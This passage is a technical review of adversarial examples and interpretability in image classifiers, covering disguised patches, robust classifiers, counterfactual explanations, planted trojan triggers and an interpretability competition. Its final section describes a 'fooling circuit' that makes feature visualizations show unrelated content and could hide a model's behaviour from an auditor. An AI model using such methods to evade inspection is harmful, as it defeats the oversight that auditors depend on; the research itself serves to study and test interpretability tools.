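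The image generator also mattered. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work that directly changed the pixels of small images to make robust classifiers disagree. People often could not recognize anything in the resulting images. With BigGAN as a prior, the images did not always look natural, but people largely agreed about which of the two classes they showed.

### A crane aimed at "pufferfish"

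Disguised attacks seem to avoid the problem of counterfactuals, because they visibly show something other than the target. One of Casper and colleagues' patches is hard to classify, though. Its target was "pufferfish". At full size it clearly shows a crane (the bird), and the attacked network also labels it "crane", but Casper and colleagues noticed that its colours and patterning resemble a pufferfish's.

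In an attack, the patch is a quarter as wide as the full picture. A crane's leg four pixels wide at full size would shrink to one pixel, while broad areas of colour would remain easier to see. Casper and colleagues suggest that the features of a crane may fade at this size while those of a pufferfish become more prominent. The same patch could then be well disguised at full size but resemble its target when used in an attack.

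They concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less disguised, and arguably the less adversarial, it is. Their automatic check and the disguise terms in the loss could easily miss this resemblance, because neither evaluated the patch at its shrunken size.

A resemblance to a pufferfish would probably not explain the whole effect, since ordinary photographs of a target class did almost nothing when pasted in as patches. But that result is an average over many classes, so this case would need a separate test with pufferfish photographs.

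Casper and colleagues also point out that recognizing a target's features is very different when the viewer already knows the target. Someone who has just read the word "pufferfish" will look for spots and a round body in an image where they might otherwise see only a crane.

Experiments on other adversarial images support this concern. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of image, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak, depended on which answers people could choose from, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of answers and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

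People asked to label the crane patch might well choose "pufferfish" over "toaster" because of the patch's colours, but they would probably choose "crane" over "pufferfish". A better test would show the patch at its actual size to people who do not know the target, and ask them to describe it in their own words. Casper and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Which kind of readability each method produces

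Averaging over transformations sometimes makes the target visible. Elsayed and colleagues see toaster-like features in the toaster patch. They also see computer-like features in a picture of a cat that an EOT attack caused a classifier to label as a computer. But they knew both targets, and the toaster patch was also optimized against five networks at once. In their informal test, a perturbed cat looked more like a dog when the attack used more networks, although they had picked a cat that already resembled a dog. These findings, together with Park and colleagues' universal perturbations, suggest that averaging over networks or photographs contributes more to target-like content than random shifts and rotations do.

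Image priors and generators mainly make the result recognizable, while its content depends on the rest of the objective. Song and colleagues kept the original class visible, feature visualization usually aims to show the target class, and disguise terms favour something that belongs to neither.

Perturbations made with robust classifiers tend to resemble the target class, and Gaziv and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence that people see the target without knowing it in advance. Because people can see the target, these perturbations are also the most likely to be counterfactuals. They can still show what a classifier associates with a class, as when an edit from zebra to horse added blue sky. But when the classifier and people agree about the final picture, that picture is not an example of a classifier error.

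None of the methods reliably produces explanatory perturbations. Disguised patches are the most promising, because the classifier is wrong and a person can name something that might be responsible. But the person may name the wrong thing. A viewer of the crane patch might conclude that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish, when the patch's colours and patterning may be raising the "pufferfish" score.

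## Does the readable content come from the classifier or from the search?

An attack produces a recognizable picture of a cat only if the classifier gives that picture a high "cat" score and the search reaches it before any of the far more numerous noise images that score just as well. Researchers can get readable results by changing either the classifier or the search, and success with each method has led to different views about where the picture comes from.

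### Two arguments with the same form

The argument for the classifier has three premises:

1. Plain PGD has no preference for images that look natural.
2. With the same size limit, it produces noise on a standard classifier and visible features of another class on a robust one.
3. Only the classifier differs between the two runs.

The conclusion is that the visible features come from the classifier. The argument for the search also has three premises:

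1. Plain PGD produces noise on a standard classifier.
2. On the same classifier, a search with an image prior or a generator produces recognizable pictures.
3. Only the search differs between the two runs.

Here the conclusion is that the constraint on the search supplies the picture.

Comparing two runs that differ in one factor shows that the factor matters, but not that it is the only source of the result. When an attacker searches through a generator, a gradient step of size η changes the image by about η J Jᵀ ∇f(x), where J is the generator's Jacobian and ∇f is the classifier's gradient. Replacing either the generator or the classifier changes this product. Evidence that readable content comes from the classifier therefore conflicts with evidence that it comes from the search only if each is taken to show that its factor is the sole source.

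Each argument also has a weakness. PGD may have no preference for natural images, but the image it starts from can account for much of the realism of a robust classifier's pictures, as the results for WEAT showed. The argument for the search does not easily explain the subject of the pictures. Direct Ascent Synthesis uses the same prior for every description, yet its pictures follow the descriptions, so the prior cannot determine their subject.

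### Four combinations of classifier and search

The two arguments draw on different cells of the same table.

| | Search without an image prior | Search with an image prior or generator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | Usually noise; well tested, including with people | Often recognizable, sometimes target-like; many pictures, but few viewers who did not know the target |
| Robust classifier | Often target-like; well tested, including with people | Usually target-like; few direct tests |

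The best comparison for the left column comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who found that only the robust network's perturbations regularly changed what people reported.

For the bottom row, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, applied three methods to the same robust ResNet-50 and asked 20 people to judge the results. People found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the images made with the researchers' own diffusion method, 48.4% of those made with a method that has no prior and only raises the target's probability within a distance limit, and 38.7% of those made with a second diffusion method, which needs different settings for each image. A prior can therefore help even with a robust classifier, but a badly tuned prior may give worse results than no prior. The best method also changed the images almost twice as much as the method without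 a prior, which may account for part of its lead.

Augustin and colleagues found an exception to the top row. They used a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that all class features would have to come from the classifier they wanted to explain. When they steered it with the gradient of an ordinary Swin transformer, a photograph of a ladybug hardly changed, although the transformer's confidence in "weevil" reached 99%. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* also reports that a gradient search over an autoencoder's codes gave only imperceptible changes. A strong image prior is therefore not always enough to make a standard classifier's gradient readable. The prior can keep the image natural by allowing only very small changes, and these may be enough to change a standard classifier's output.

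The lower left cell also has exceptions, which suggest that a robust classifier is not enough on its own to produce readable content. Networks smoothed with weak noise yield scattered parts of objects, and the small pictures made to expose disagreements between robust classifiers are often unrecognizable. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) claim only that adversarial training makes most attacks either fail or produce meaningful, perceptible changes.

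The attack by Heshmati and colleagues shows how much the form of the search can still matter. It penalizes changes according to how many overlapping groups of pixels they affect. Suppose each group has four pixels in a row and a new group starts at every second pixel. Changing two neighbouring pixels can then affect only two groups, while changing two distant pixels affects four, so the penalty favours compact regions over scattered pixels. Heshmati and colleagues report that on robust models their attack replaces key regions with features of the target class, and that earlier structured attacks did not offer such explanations. If this comparison of their own method with its rivals is right, a robust classifier's features become visible only when the search concentrates its changes suitably.

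None of these experiments tests all four combinations of classifier and search with the same images, size limits and viewers, so it is unclear whether a prior adds more to a standard classifier than to a robust one.

### Perturbations averaged over 270 classifiers

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found readable content without using an image prior. They suspected that people cannot read ordinary perturbations because the gradients are noisy and each network has learned only some of an object's features. Averaging over many networks should reduce the noise and combine the partial features.

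They downloaded 270 ImageNet classifiers of many designs and chose 200 photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten copies with slight random noise per classifier, attacked each copy separately, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. They did this with three gradient attacks, including the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD.

In untargeted attacks, the average looked like the object in the photograph with its light and dark parts reversed. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding such a pattern reduces the contrast of the features that classifiers use. For example, if a shark's fin has a brightness of 0.4 and the water around it 0.5, raising the fin by 0.02 and lowering the water by 0.02 cuts the contrast from 0.10 to 0.06.

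To test whether people could read the averaged perturbations, the researchers split the 200 BIM perturbations into four sets and had twelve people label each set, choosing from the 20 classes. Excluding the highest and lowest scores for each set, people named the original class 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% by chance. VGG-16, a classifier that was not among the 270, identified the original class for 56.0% of the averaged perturbations, but for only 5.5% of perturbations from a single ResNet-50. The averaged perturbations are thus recognizable, but they show the original class instead of the target class.

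In targeted attacks, the average instead added features of the target class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. A Siamese cat attacked towards "tiger" gained orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes, and a hen attacked towards "cock" gained a larger, redder comb. This effect was subtler, and they looked for it in pairs of similar classes. With dissimilar classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, so different networks add different features, which tend to cancel in the average. The test with people covered only untargeted attacks.

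Menn and colleagues then tested which part of the perturbation lowered accuracy. They used hand-drawn outlines to separate the object from the background, and changed every pixel in the chosen region by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the perturbation. The table gives the average accuracy of four classifiers that were not among the 270. One of the four was the ResNet-50 that the single-network perturbations came from.

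| Perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| From one network, whole image (BIM) | 63.3% |
| Averaged, whole image (BIM) | 13.2% |
| Averaged, object only (range for three attacks) | 32–37% |
| Averaged, background only (range for three attacks) | 61–69% |

The difference is more impressive because the objects covered less area than the backgrounds. It shows that the classifiers are more sensitive to changes in the object region, but the visible shape may not be what misled them. That region also contains any fine detail that survived the averaging, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the shape from that of the detail. Blurring the perturbation inside the outline, then testing the blurred part and the detail removed by blurring on their own, would separate them.

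### Averaging over models as a filter

Menn and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new information, because the averaged perturbations still fool classifiers. When they repeated the experiment without the random noise, the shapes were fainter, but the results for object and background were nearly the same, so the shapes do not come from the noise.

However, a filter can change what people see without adding anything. Suppose each network's perturbation consists of a part shared by all the networks and a part specific to that network, and the shared part makes up only 1% of the squared length. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging over 270 networks leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the squared length of the specific part by 270. The shared part then makes up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/270), or about 73%, of the average's squared length, so a viewer would mainly see the shared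 part.

The measurements fit this picture qualitatively. Perturbations made by different attacks on one network had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31, and averaging over networks, without added noise, raised these to between 0.40 and 0.58. The stronger effect on other classifiers is also expected if averaging selects what many networks share. This stronger effect does not show that an attack on one network works mainly through the shared part.

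If each network's perturbation comes from a single gradient step, their average is exactly the perturbation of a committee that averages the networks' losses. Menn and colleagues took many steps on each network separately, so the equivalence is only approximate for their attacks. The readable content is therefore mainly a property of the committee.

Still, averaging unrelated noise would not produce a shark, so the shape must come from the networks or from the photograph. In the masking effect, the photograph is a plausible source because it already contains the outline. Averaging perturbations from 270 untrained networks would help to decide between the two. If that average also showed a shark, the outline would be weak evidence of what the classifiers learned in training. The generation effect is less open to this doubt, because the hen had no large red comb to copy.

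### Useful features that people cannot read

The parts that averaging removes may still matter to a classifier. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed photographs to fool a standard classifier and labelled each one with its target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these photographs, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

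In one version, the targets were random, so the visible object was unrelated to the label. In another, every class got the label of the next class on a list, so a classifier that learned from the visible object would give wrong answers on the test. In both versions, the new classifier did much better than chance. It could only have learned the correct association from the perturbations, which looked like noise to people.

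In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations also contained faint robust features of the target class. This paper was one of the replies introduced in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). With random targets, the new classifier reached 88% accuracy, and robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of it. Menn and colleagues likewise suggest that readable features hidden in the perturbations partly explain the result. Goh's figure is a lower limit, so it does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from features that people cannot read.

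A feature can certainly be useful without being readable. In a second reply, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for how useful a feature remains under attack. If the feature f has been scaled to mean zero and variance one, and y is the label, its remaining correlation with the label is

E[ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y f(x + δ) ]

The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which contain 10,000 values that are nearly pure noise, are an example. The mean of these values has a correlation of 0.97 with the label, but an attacker who can shift every value by 0.08 can change the correlation to −0.97. A person shown the values as an image would see static, because the signal in each is only 4% as large as the noise.

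Other perturbations may contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes how to construct adversarial examples that exploit aberrations in a classifier instead of properties of the data.

These results weaken an assumption behind both arguments. When a search without a prior returns noise, the noise may contain useful features that the classifier has learned but people cannot see, or it may reflect only an accident of the classifier's weights. A prior that replaces the noise with a picture removes either one from the result.

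### Borrowing a robust classifier to explain another

Since the diffusion model alone gave almost no visible changes for a standard classifier, Augustin and colleagues added the gradient of a robust one. Let v be the gradient of the classifier to be explained and w the gradient of the robust classifier, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, the method follows w. Otherwise it follows the nearest direction to w that lies within 30 degrees of v:

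u = cos(30°) v + sin(30°) p

where p is the direction of the part of w that is perpendicular to v. The set of directions within 30 degrees of v forms a cone, so the technique is called cone projection.

The method rescales the result, so the length of each step does not depend on how closely the two gradients align. A small step along u raises the explained classifier's log-probability at cos 30°, or 87%, of the fastest possible rate. By squared length, three quarters of u comes from the explained classifier and one quarter from p. These numbers suggest that the explained classifier mostly determines the direction of each step, but they do not measure what a viewer sees.

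In the two-pixel example, let the standard gradient be (1, 5) and the robust one (1, 0), which are 79 degrees apart. Cone projection gives about (0.66, 0.75). Suppose the image prior then shrinks changes in the second pixel to a hundredth of their size, because that pixel hardly varies in real images. The result is about (0.66, 0.008), so nearly all the visible change is in the first pixel. The robust classifier's part contributed 0.49 of that 0.66, and the explained classifier's part contributed 0.17. The robust classifier therefore supplied about three quarters of the visible change, although its part made up only a quarter of the projected direction's squared length.

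Real gradients are also far apart. When generating counterfactuals for 100 images, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* found that 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60 degrees apart, so cone projection was almost always active. The pictures also looked much like those made with the robust classifier alone, which is why the paper treats that classifier as a confounder.

### Steering with an untrained classifier

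Suppose we replace the classifier with a network whose weights are random and leave the rest of the method unchanged. This network has learned nothing about cats, so if the picture reliably gains features of a cat when the target is "cat", those features must come from something other than the classifier.

A search over a GAN's codes would probably produce a recognizable picture whatever the classifier, because most codes produce some object. Recognizable content alone is therefore no evidence about the classifier. Pictures that resemble the target class more often than expected by chance would be evidence, provided that neither the generator nor a helper network has information about which class is the target.

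Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran this control with Augustin and colleagues' method. They changed 50 photographs from each of six classes towards a similar class, such as cheetah to leopard. They did this for several trained classifiers and for an AlexNet with random weights, with and without cone projection. They then used other trained networks to test whether each result belonged to the target class. The ranges in the table show how the results varied across these testing networks.

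| Classifier being explained | It gives the target label: with / without cone projection | Other networks give the target label: with cone projection | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% / 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |
| AlexNet, trained | 99% / 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% / 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% / 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% / 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |

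With an untrained classifier, the method still produced pictures that other networks assigned to the target class up to 23% of the time. Without the gradient borrowed from the robust classifier, this almost never happened. Väth and colleagues reasonably conclude that the robust classifier had been shaping the pictures.

The last column also compares standard and robust classifiers under the same constrained search. Most other networks assigned the target label to images made with the robust classifier, but usually not to images made with the standard classifiers, even though the standard classifiers assigned that label themselves. So for this diffusion method, the prior does not make up for the lack of a robust gradient.

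The trained classifiers added something to the borrowed gradient, but it is unclear whether people would see it. The Swin transformer gave the target label to 54% of the pictures made to explain ConvNeXt and 14% of the untrained network's pictures. The difference was much smaller for the robust ResNet-50, at 28% and 21%. ConvNeXt may have contributed visible features that the robust network did not detect, or faint patterns that fool standard networks in similar ways. Testing viewers who did not know the target could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study used only networks to label the pictures.

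Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the classifier being explained does not label as the target. This would remove all the pictures made with the untrained network. It would not solve the problem for trained classifiers, because they usually give the target label whichever network supplied the visible features.

### Filters and distances that contain knowledge of the target

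*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* replaces the robust classifier with a filter. Its diffusion model can make predictions with or without a class name, and the difference between the two predictions gives a direction towards the class, as in the work of Ganz and colleagues. At each position in the code, the filter keeps the explained classifier's gradient if it lies within about 50 degrees of this direction and sets it to zero otherwise. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, the filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but reduced the share of pictures that got the target label from 98.4% to 83.1%.

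The paper points out that only the explained classifier and the diffusion model's class-free prediction directly change the picture. But the filter selects changes using what the diffusion model has learned about the class. The text-guided version uses a form of Stable Diffusion, whose code has four numbers at each position. In four dimensions, a random direction lies within 50 degrees of a given one about 12% of the time. An untrained classifier with random gradients would therefore pass the filter at about one position in eight, where its gradient would point roughly towards the class. The method then rescales what is left to a fixed length. It could plausibly draw features of the target class even if the classifier had learned nothing about that class, so the untrained-classifier control would be valuable here too. All four classifiers in the paper's main experiments were trained.

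*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses a robust network to measure distance. To explain a standard classifier that separates cats from dogs, for example, the method takes a photograph of each animal and finds a code for each photograph in an image generator. It then looks for a path between the codes along which a robust ResNet-50's activations change as little as possible. This first stage does not use the classifier being explained.

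In the second stage, the end of the path can move, and an added loss favours images that the explained classifier labels "dog". Periodically, the method finds the points on the path with this label and shortens the path so that it ends at the one closest to the original. The dog's features therefore come largely from a real photograph and the generator, and the robust network favours gradual changes. The explained classifier helps adjust the end point, but much of its contribution is determining how far along the path the picture must go.

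That distance can show, for instance, that one classifier requires a more dog-like face than another before changing its answer. However, two classifiers that change their answers at the same point could lead to almost the same picture, even if one relies on the ears and the other on the fur.

The paper's comparison methods search the same generators without a robust distance, and their results often look adversarial. So a generator alone is again not enough to make a standard classifier's counterfactuals readable. The new method also scores higher on a test of whether its pictures lie among real images of the target class (0.74, against 0.05 for the best alternative). That test measures closeness in a robust network's feature space, so it may favour a method built around such features.

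### A classifier that uses only a faint mark

In a second thought experiment, the classifier relies on a cue that no viewer would notice. Suppose a camera leaves one pixel slightly too bright in every cat photograph, and the classifier uses only that pixel. Let x₁ be how cat-like the animal is and x₂ the pixel's extra brightness, with x₂ = 0.01x₁ in real photographs. The classifier's "cat" score is 100x₂. A second classifier uses only the animal, and its score is x₁. The two scores are equal on every real photograph.

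A plain gradient is enough to tell the classifiers apart. It is (0, 100) for the first, which looks like a single bright dot, and (1, 0) for the second, which looks like a cat. Both gradients are correct, but only the second is readable.

Suppose the search instead runs through a generator that has learned these photographs, and raising the generator's code by 1 changes the image by (1, 0.01). This raises the first classifier's score by 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the second's by 1 as well, so the search changes the image in the same way for both. A viewer would see the same cat appear each time and would naturally conclude that both classifiers recognize the animal.

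The error can occur even with a good generator. This one reproduces the data perfectly, including the mark, and it draws a cat because the mark never appears in the data without one. If the generator had not learned the mark, the first classifier's gradient with respect to the code would be zero and the search would not move. Using the gradient of a separate robust classifier would make the error worse, because cone projection could then draw the animal even though the first classifier ignores it.

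### Where the classifier ends and the search begins

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the classifier and what counts as the search. EOT against a classifier f is an ordinary attack on the smoothed classifier F(x) = E[f(t(x))]. Similarly, a search through a generator G is an ordinary search on the function h(z) = f(G(z)), which maps a code to a score. The readable content comes from the classifier (F or h, not f) if we count the transformations or the generator as part of it, and from a constraint on the search if we count them as part of the search.

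The choice of words does not settle what we can learn from the picture about f, the network that someone actually uses. The two cat classifiers have different f but the same h. More generally, if the gradients of two classifiers differ only in directions that J Jᵀ discards, a small step through the generator changes the picture in the same way for both. When the code is short, J Jᵀ discards nearly all directions.

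Averaging over transformations can hide less. If the score is linear, averaging it over noise hides nothing, so the averaged score F and the original score f give the same picture, even if that picture is unreadable. Averaging over random shifts, however, would blur away the dot in the cat photographs.

Adversarial training is neither part of the original classifier nor part of the search, because it produces a new network with different weights. Features that appear when a plain search is run on this robust network belong to it. But when researchers use the robust network to interpret a standard classifier trained on the same photographs, it adds content from outside that classifier, as a generator does.

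To separate the classifier's contribution from the search's, one can change only the classifier and see how much the picture changes. Wybitul and colleagues came close to this test when they used the same prior at several layers of one model and found animals at some layers but not at others. Running the method on an untrained network gives a baseline for what it can draw without anything a classifier has learned. A classifier that relies on a mark planted in its training images would be a harder test, because the prior may hide the mark that leads to its correct answers.

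## Is the reading true of the classifier?

A person's reading of what an adversarial patch shows is a hypothesis about the classifier, and it may be wrong. Casper and colleagues ask whether their attacks work because of qualities people can interpret or because of "hidden motifs" that people overlook.

Two patches can look the same even if one raises the target score only through its visible content and the other only through a hidden pattern, so inspecting a patch can't show which is responsible. An ordinary photograph with the same visible content separates the two cases, because it would contain the hidden pattern only by coincidence. If the photograph also causes the error, the visible content probably matters.

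### The copy/paste test by hand

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to make the classifier err. The traffic light that moved the classifier from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly" is an example. Casper and colleagues chose it after they searched their bee-to-fly patches for anything that resembled a natural object and noticed the coloured balls. Similarly, pasting a blue object beside an Indian elephant could produce "African elephant".

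These results show that natural objects can cause the errors, but the bee result could have other explanations. The traffic light covers part of the photograph, and the classifier was only 55% confident before it was added. Pasting other objects of the same size in the same place would show whether covering that area is enough to cause the error. The result also doesn't prove that the original patch worked because of its balls, since that patch may also have contained a hidden pattern.

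The selection of examples is a bigger problem. For each attack, a person chose what to paste and could try up to ten natural patches. The published examples are the six pictures, out of 50, in which the target's confidence rose most. Suppose that pasting in any patch made the classifier label 10% of bee pictures "fly", independently for each picture. A given patch would then succeed on six or more of the 50 pictures 38% of the time, and at least one of ten patches would do so more than 99% of the time. If the rate were 5%, the chance that at least one of ten patches would do so would still be 32%. Six good examples therefore show that the error exists, but not that it is common or that bright round objects cause it more often than other objects. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept.

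They also tried feature visualization as a source of ideas. They synthesized six images for each class by maximizing the class's score, then checked them for the features that had worked. They found little sign of traffic lights in the "fly" images, and the "African elephant" images were no bluer than the "Indian elephant" ones.

A likely reason is that these images are not made for any particular source photograph. Suppose the "fly" score contains a term b × r, where b measures how strongly the image shows a bee and r how strongly it shows bright round objects. In a blank image b is 0, so increasing r doesn't change this term, and the term doesn't push the search to draw balls. In a bee photograph b is 1, so any increase in r raises the score by the same amount. But the comparison is informal, because the researchers judged the images themselves and already knew which objects to look for.

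### Automating the choice of photographs

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the procedure in 2022 with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, describe how it works:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with an image generator for a chosen source and target class.
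2. Pass them and about 265,000 natural images through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer before the class scores.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations point in the direction most similar to those of a synthetic patch. Leave out any image for which the target is among the classifier's top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source photographs and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

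The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to the more effective synthetic patches and to activations that are consistent across them. If an activation averages 2 over the ten patches with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the standard deviation exceeds the average, the weight is 0.

SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, and most showed features similar to those that people had chosen. The researchers then tried to make images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes register as each of the five classes that a ResNet-18 most often confused with it. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the rate of the target label by at least 50 percentage points.

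| Natural patches | Successful |
|---|---|
| SNAFUE, similar classes, all ten per attack | 6.9% |
| SNAFUE, similar classes, best one per attack | 19% |
| Pieces of target-class photographs, screened at the same ratio | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, from clothing to traffic objects | 0.1% |

Photographs that the classifier did not associate strongly with the target worked about two thirds as often as pieces of the target. This is good evidence that combinations of natural objects can mislead a classifier. To show how much the synthetic patches helped, the researchers would also need to screen 300 random photographs for each attack, because the best ten of any 300 will look better than average.

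The last row is the most relevant to hidden patterns. Between clothing and traffic objects, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. When the classes are unrelated, much of the synthetic patches' effect seems to come from something that similar photographs lack. That could be a hidden pattern or a visible feature in a stronger form than photographs contain.

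SNAFUE may also have missed better photographs. In one test, the researchers used a network with planted errors, four of which could be triggered by inserting a small picture. They added those four pictures to the collection, and SNAFUE put the right one among its top ten for only two of the four errors. Its results can also be hard to interpret. For an attack from "redbone" to "vizsla", two breeds of dog, several of the chosen photographs shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass. A person would still have to vary these one at a time to learn which mattered.

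### Planted triggers

Nobody has a list of an ordinary classifier's true errors to check a reading against. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet50. A trojan is a deliberately implanted association between a trigger and a wrong label. They implanted these by fine-tuning the network on ImageNet with a small share of the images relabelled, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

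| Type | Triggers | How the trigger appears | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | small picture inserted in the photograph | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | whole photograph redrawn in that texture | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | object already in the photograph | 31–43% |

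A photograph containing a fork, for example, should produce "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on photographs of one class. A green star, for instance, produced "orangutan" only when it was on a wallet.

The researchers tested seven existing tools and two new ones, SNAFUE and a version of their patch attack that fine-tunes the generator instead of perturbing its activations. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. They then showed the images to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all the tools together. Each person tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

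| Tool | What shapes the image | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a trojan detector | penalties on the size of the trigger | among the worst |
| Feature visualization in wave coordinates, two versions | bias towards coarse patterns | among the worst |
| Feature visualization with a small position-to-colour network, class score | the small network | among the best |
| The same, internal units | the small network | less effective than the class score |
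| Adversarial patch | random transformations, smoothness penalty | relatively successful |
| Feature-level patch, perturbed generator | generator and random transformations | among the best |
| Feature-level patch, fine-tuned generator | generator and random transformations | among the best |
| SNAFUE | real photographs, selected with generator patches | among the best |
| All nine together | all of the above | 49% |

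No single tool let people identify the triggers more than half the time. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives a success rate of 49% with all nine tools together, which was not significantly better than the best single tool. No tool helped people find the four style triggers. If people guessed on those, 49% overall would mean about 67% on the other eight triggers.

The tools that combined a generator with random transformations did well. Ordinary adversarial patches, which use transformations but no generator, were also fairly successful, while TABOR, which has only a weak prior, was not. One form of feature visualization was among the best tools even though it used no trained generator, so a generator is not essential. The tools differ in too many other ways to attribute their ranking to the generator or the transformations alone.

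The choice of triggers favours strong priors. The researchers picked objects that the public would easily recognize, so *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicts that heavily constrained images will work well. If a classifier relied on a faint mark, a tool that always draws objects could do worse than one that draws noise. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues warn that finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary errors.

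Multiple-choice questions can also make a tool look better than it is. TABOR's images were essentially noise, but the researchers suspect that they sometimes resembled the right option more than the wrong ones by chance. Replacing people with CLIP did not solve the problem, because CLIP's answers were less accurate and less consistent than theirs.

Even so, the synthesis tools compared well with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the classifier. The researchers gave 16 of these methods images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger's location better than a simple edge detector, and only one consistently did. That method covers parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes.

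### Guessing four secret triggers

The same network had four more trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses of five teams. Each column heading gives the true trigger and the label it produced.

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
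|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Improved fine-tuned generator | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |

Some of the wrong guesses are plausible associations, since boxing gloves are used with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. The team using SNAFUE may have correctly identified what the classifier associates with the target class but still missed the planted error.

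FEUD first optimizes a trigger, then describes it in words with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model. It produced the most realistic images in the competition, yet one of its guesses was wrong. Redrawing makes the trigger easier to read but can also turn an ambiguous shape into a definite object that the classifier doesn't respond to.

Prototype Generation argues that strong image priors can produce artefacts that look sensible but do not reflect what the model has learned. It instead optimizes pixels directly, with random transformations and a light penalty on fine detail. This method found three of the four triggers, so most of them did not require a strong prior.

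*TextCAVs* (2024) describes a method that converts the name of a concept into a direction among the classifier's activations and measures how much the target score rises along it, without producing an image. This method identified all four triggers. So did the improved generator, which also set a new record for helping people recognize the 12 known triggers. But both methods can compare the altered network with a clean one, which someone debugging an ordinary classifier doesn't have.

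### Networks with misleading visualizations

Planted triggers test whether a synthesized image can help. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how badly such an image can mislead. They altered networks so that feature visualizations showed something unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small classifier E. E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization, which is easy to detect because the search starts from noise. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

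B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives D = 1, F = 8 and E = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A behaves like the feather unit. During a visualization E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search then follows the donut unit's gradient and produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every class unit of Inception-V1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle use such a circuit to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though the researchers do not know whether this will become a realistic threat.

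They also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. For each layer, they compared the activations caused by a class's visualization with those caused by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were only as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

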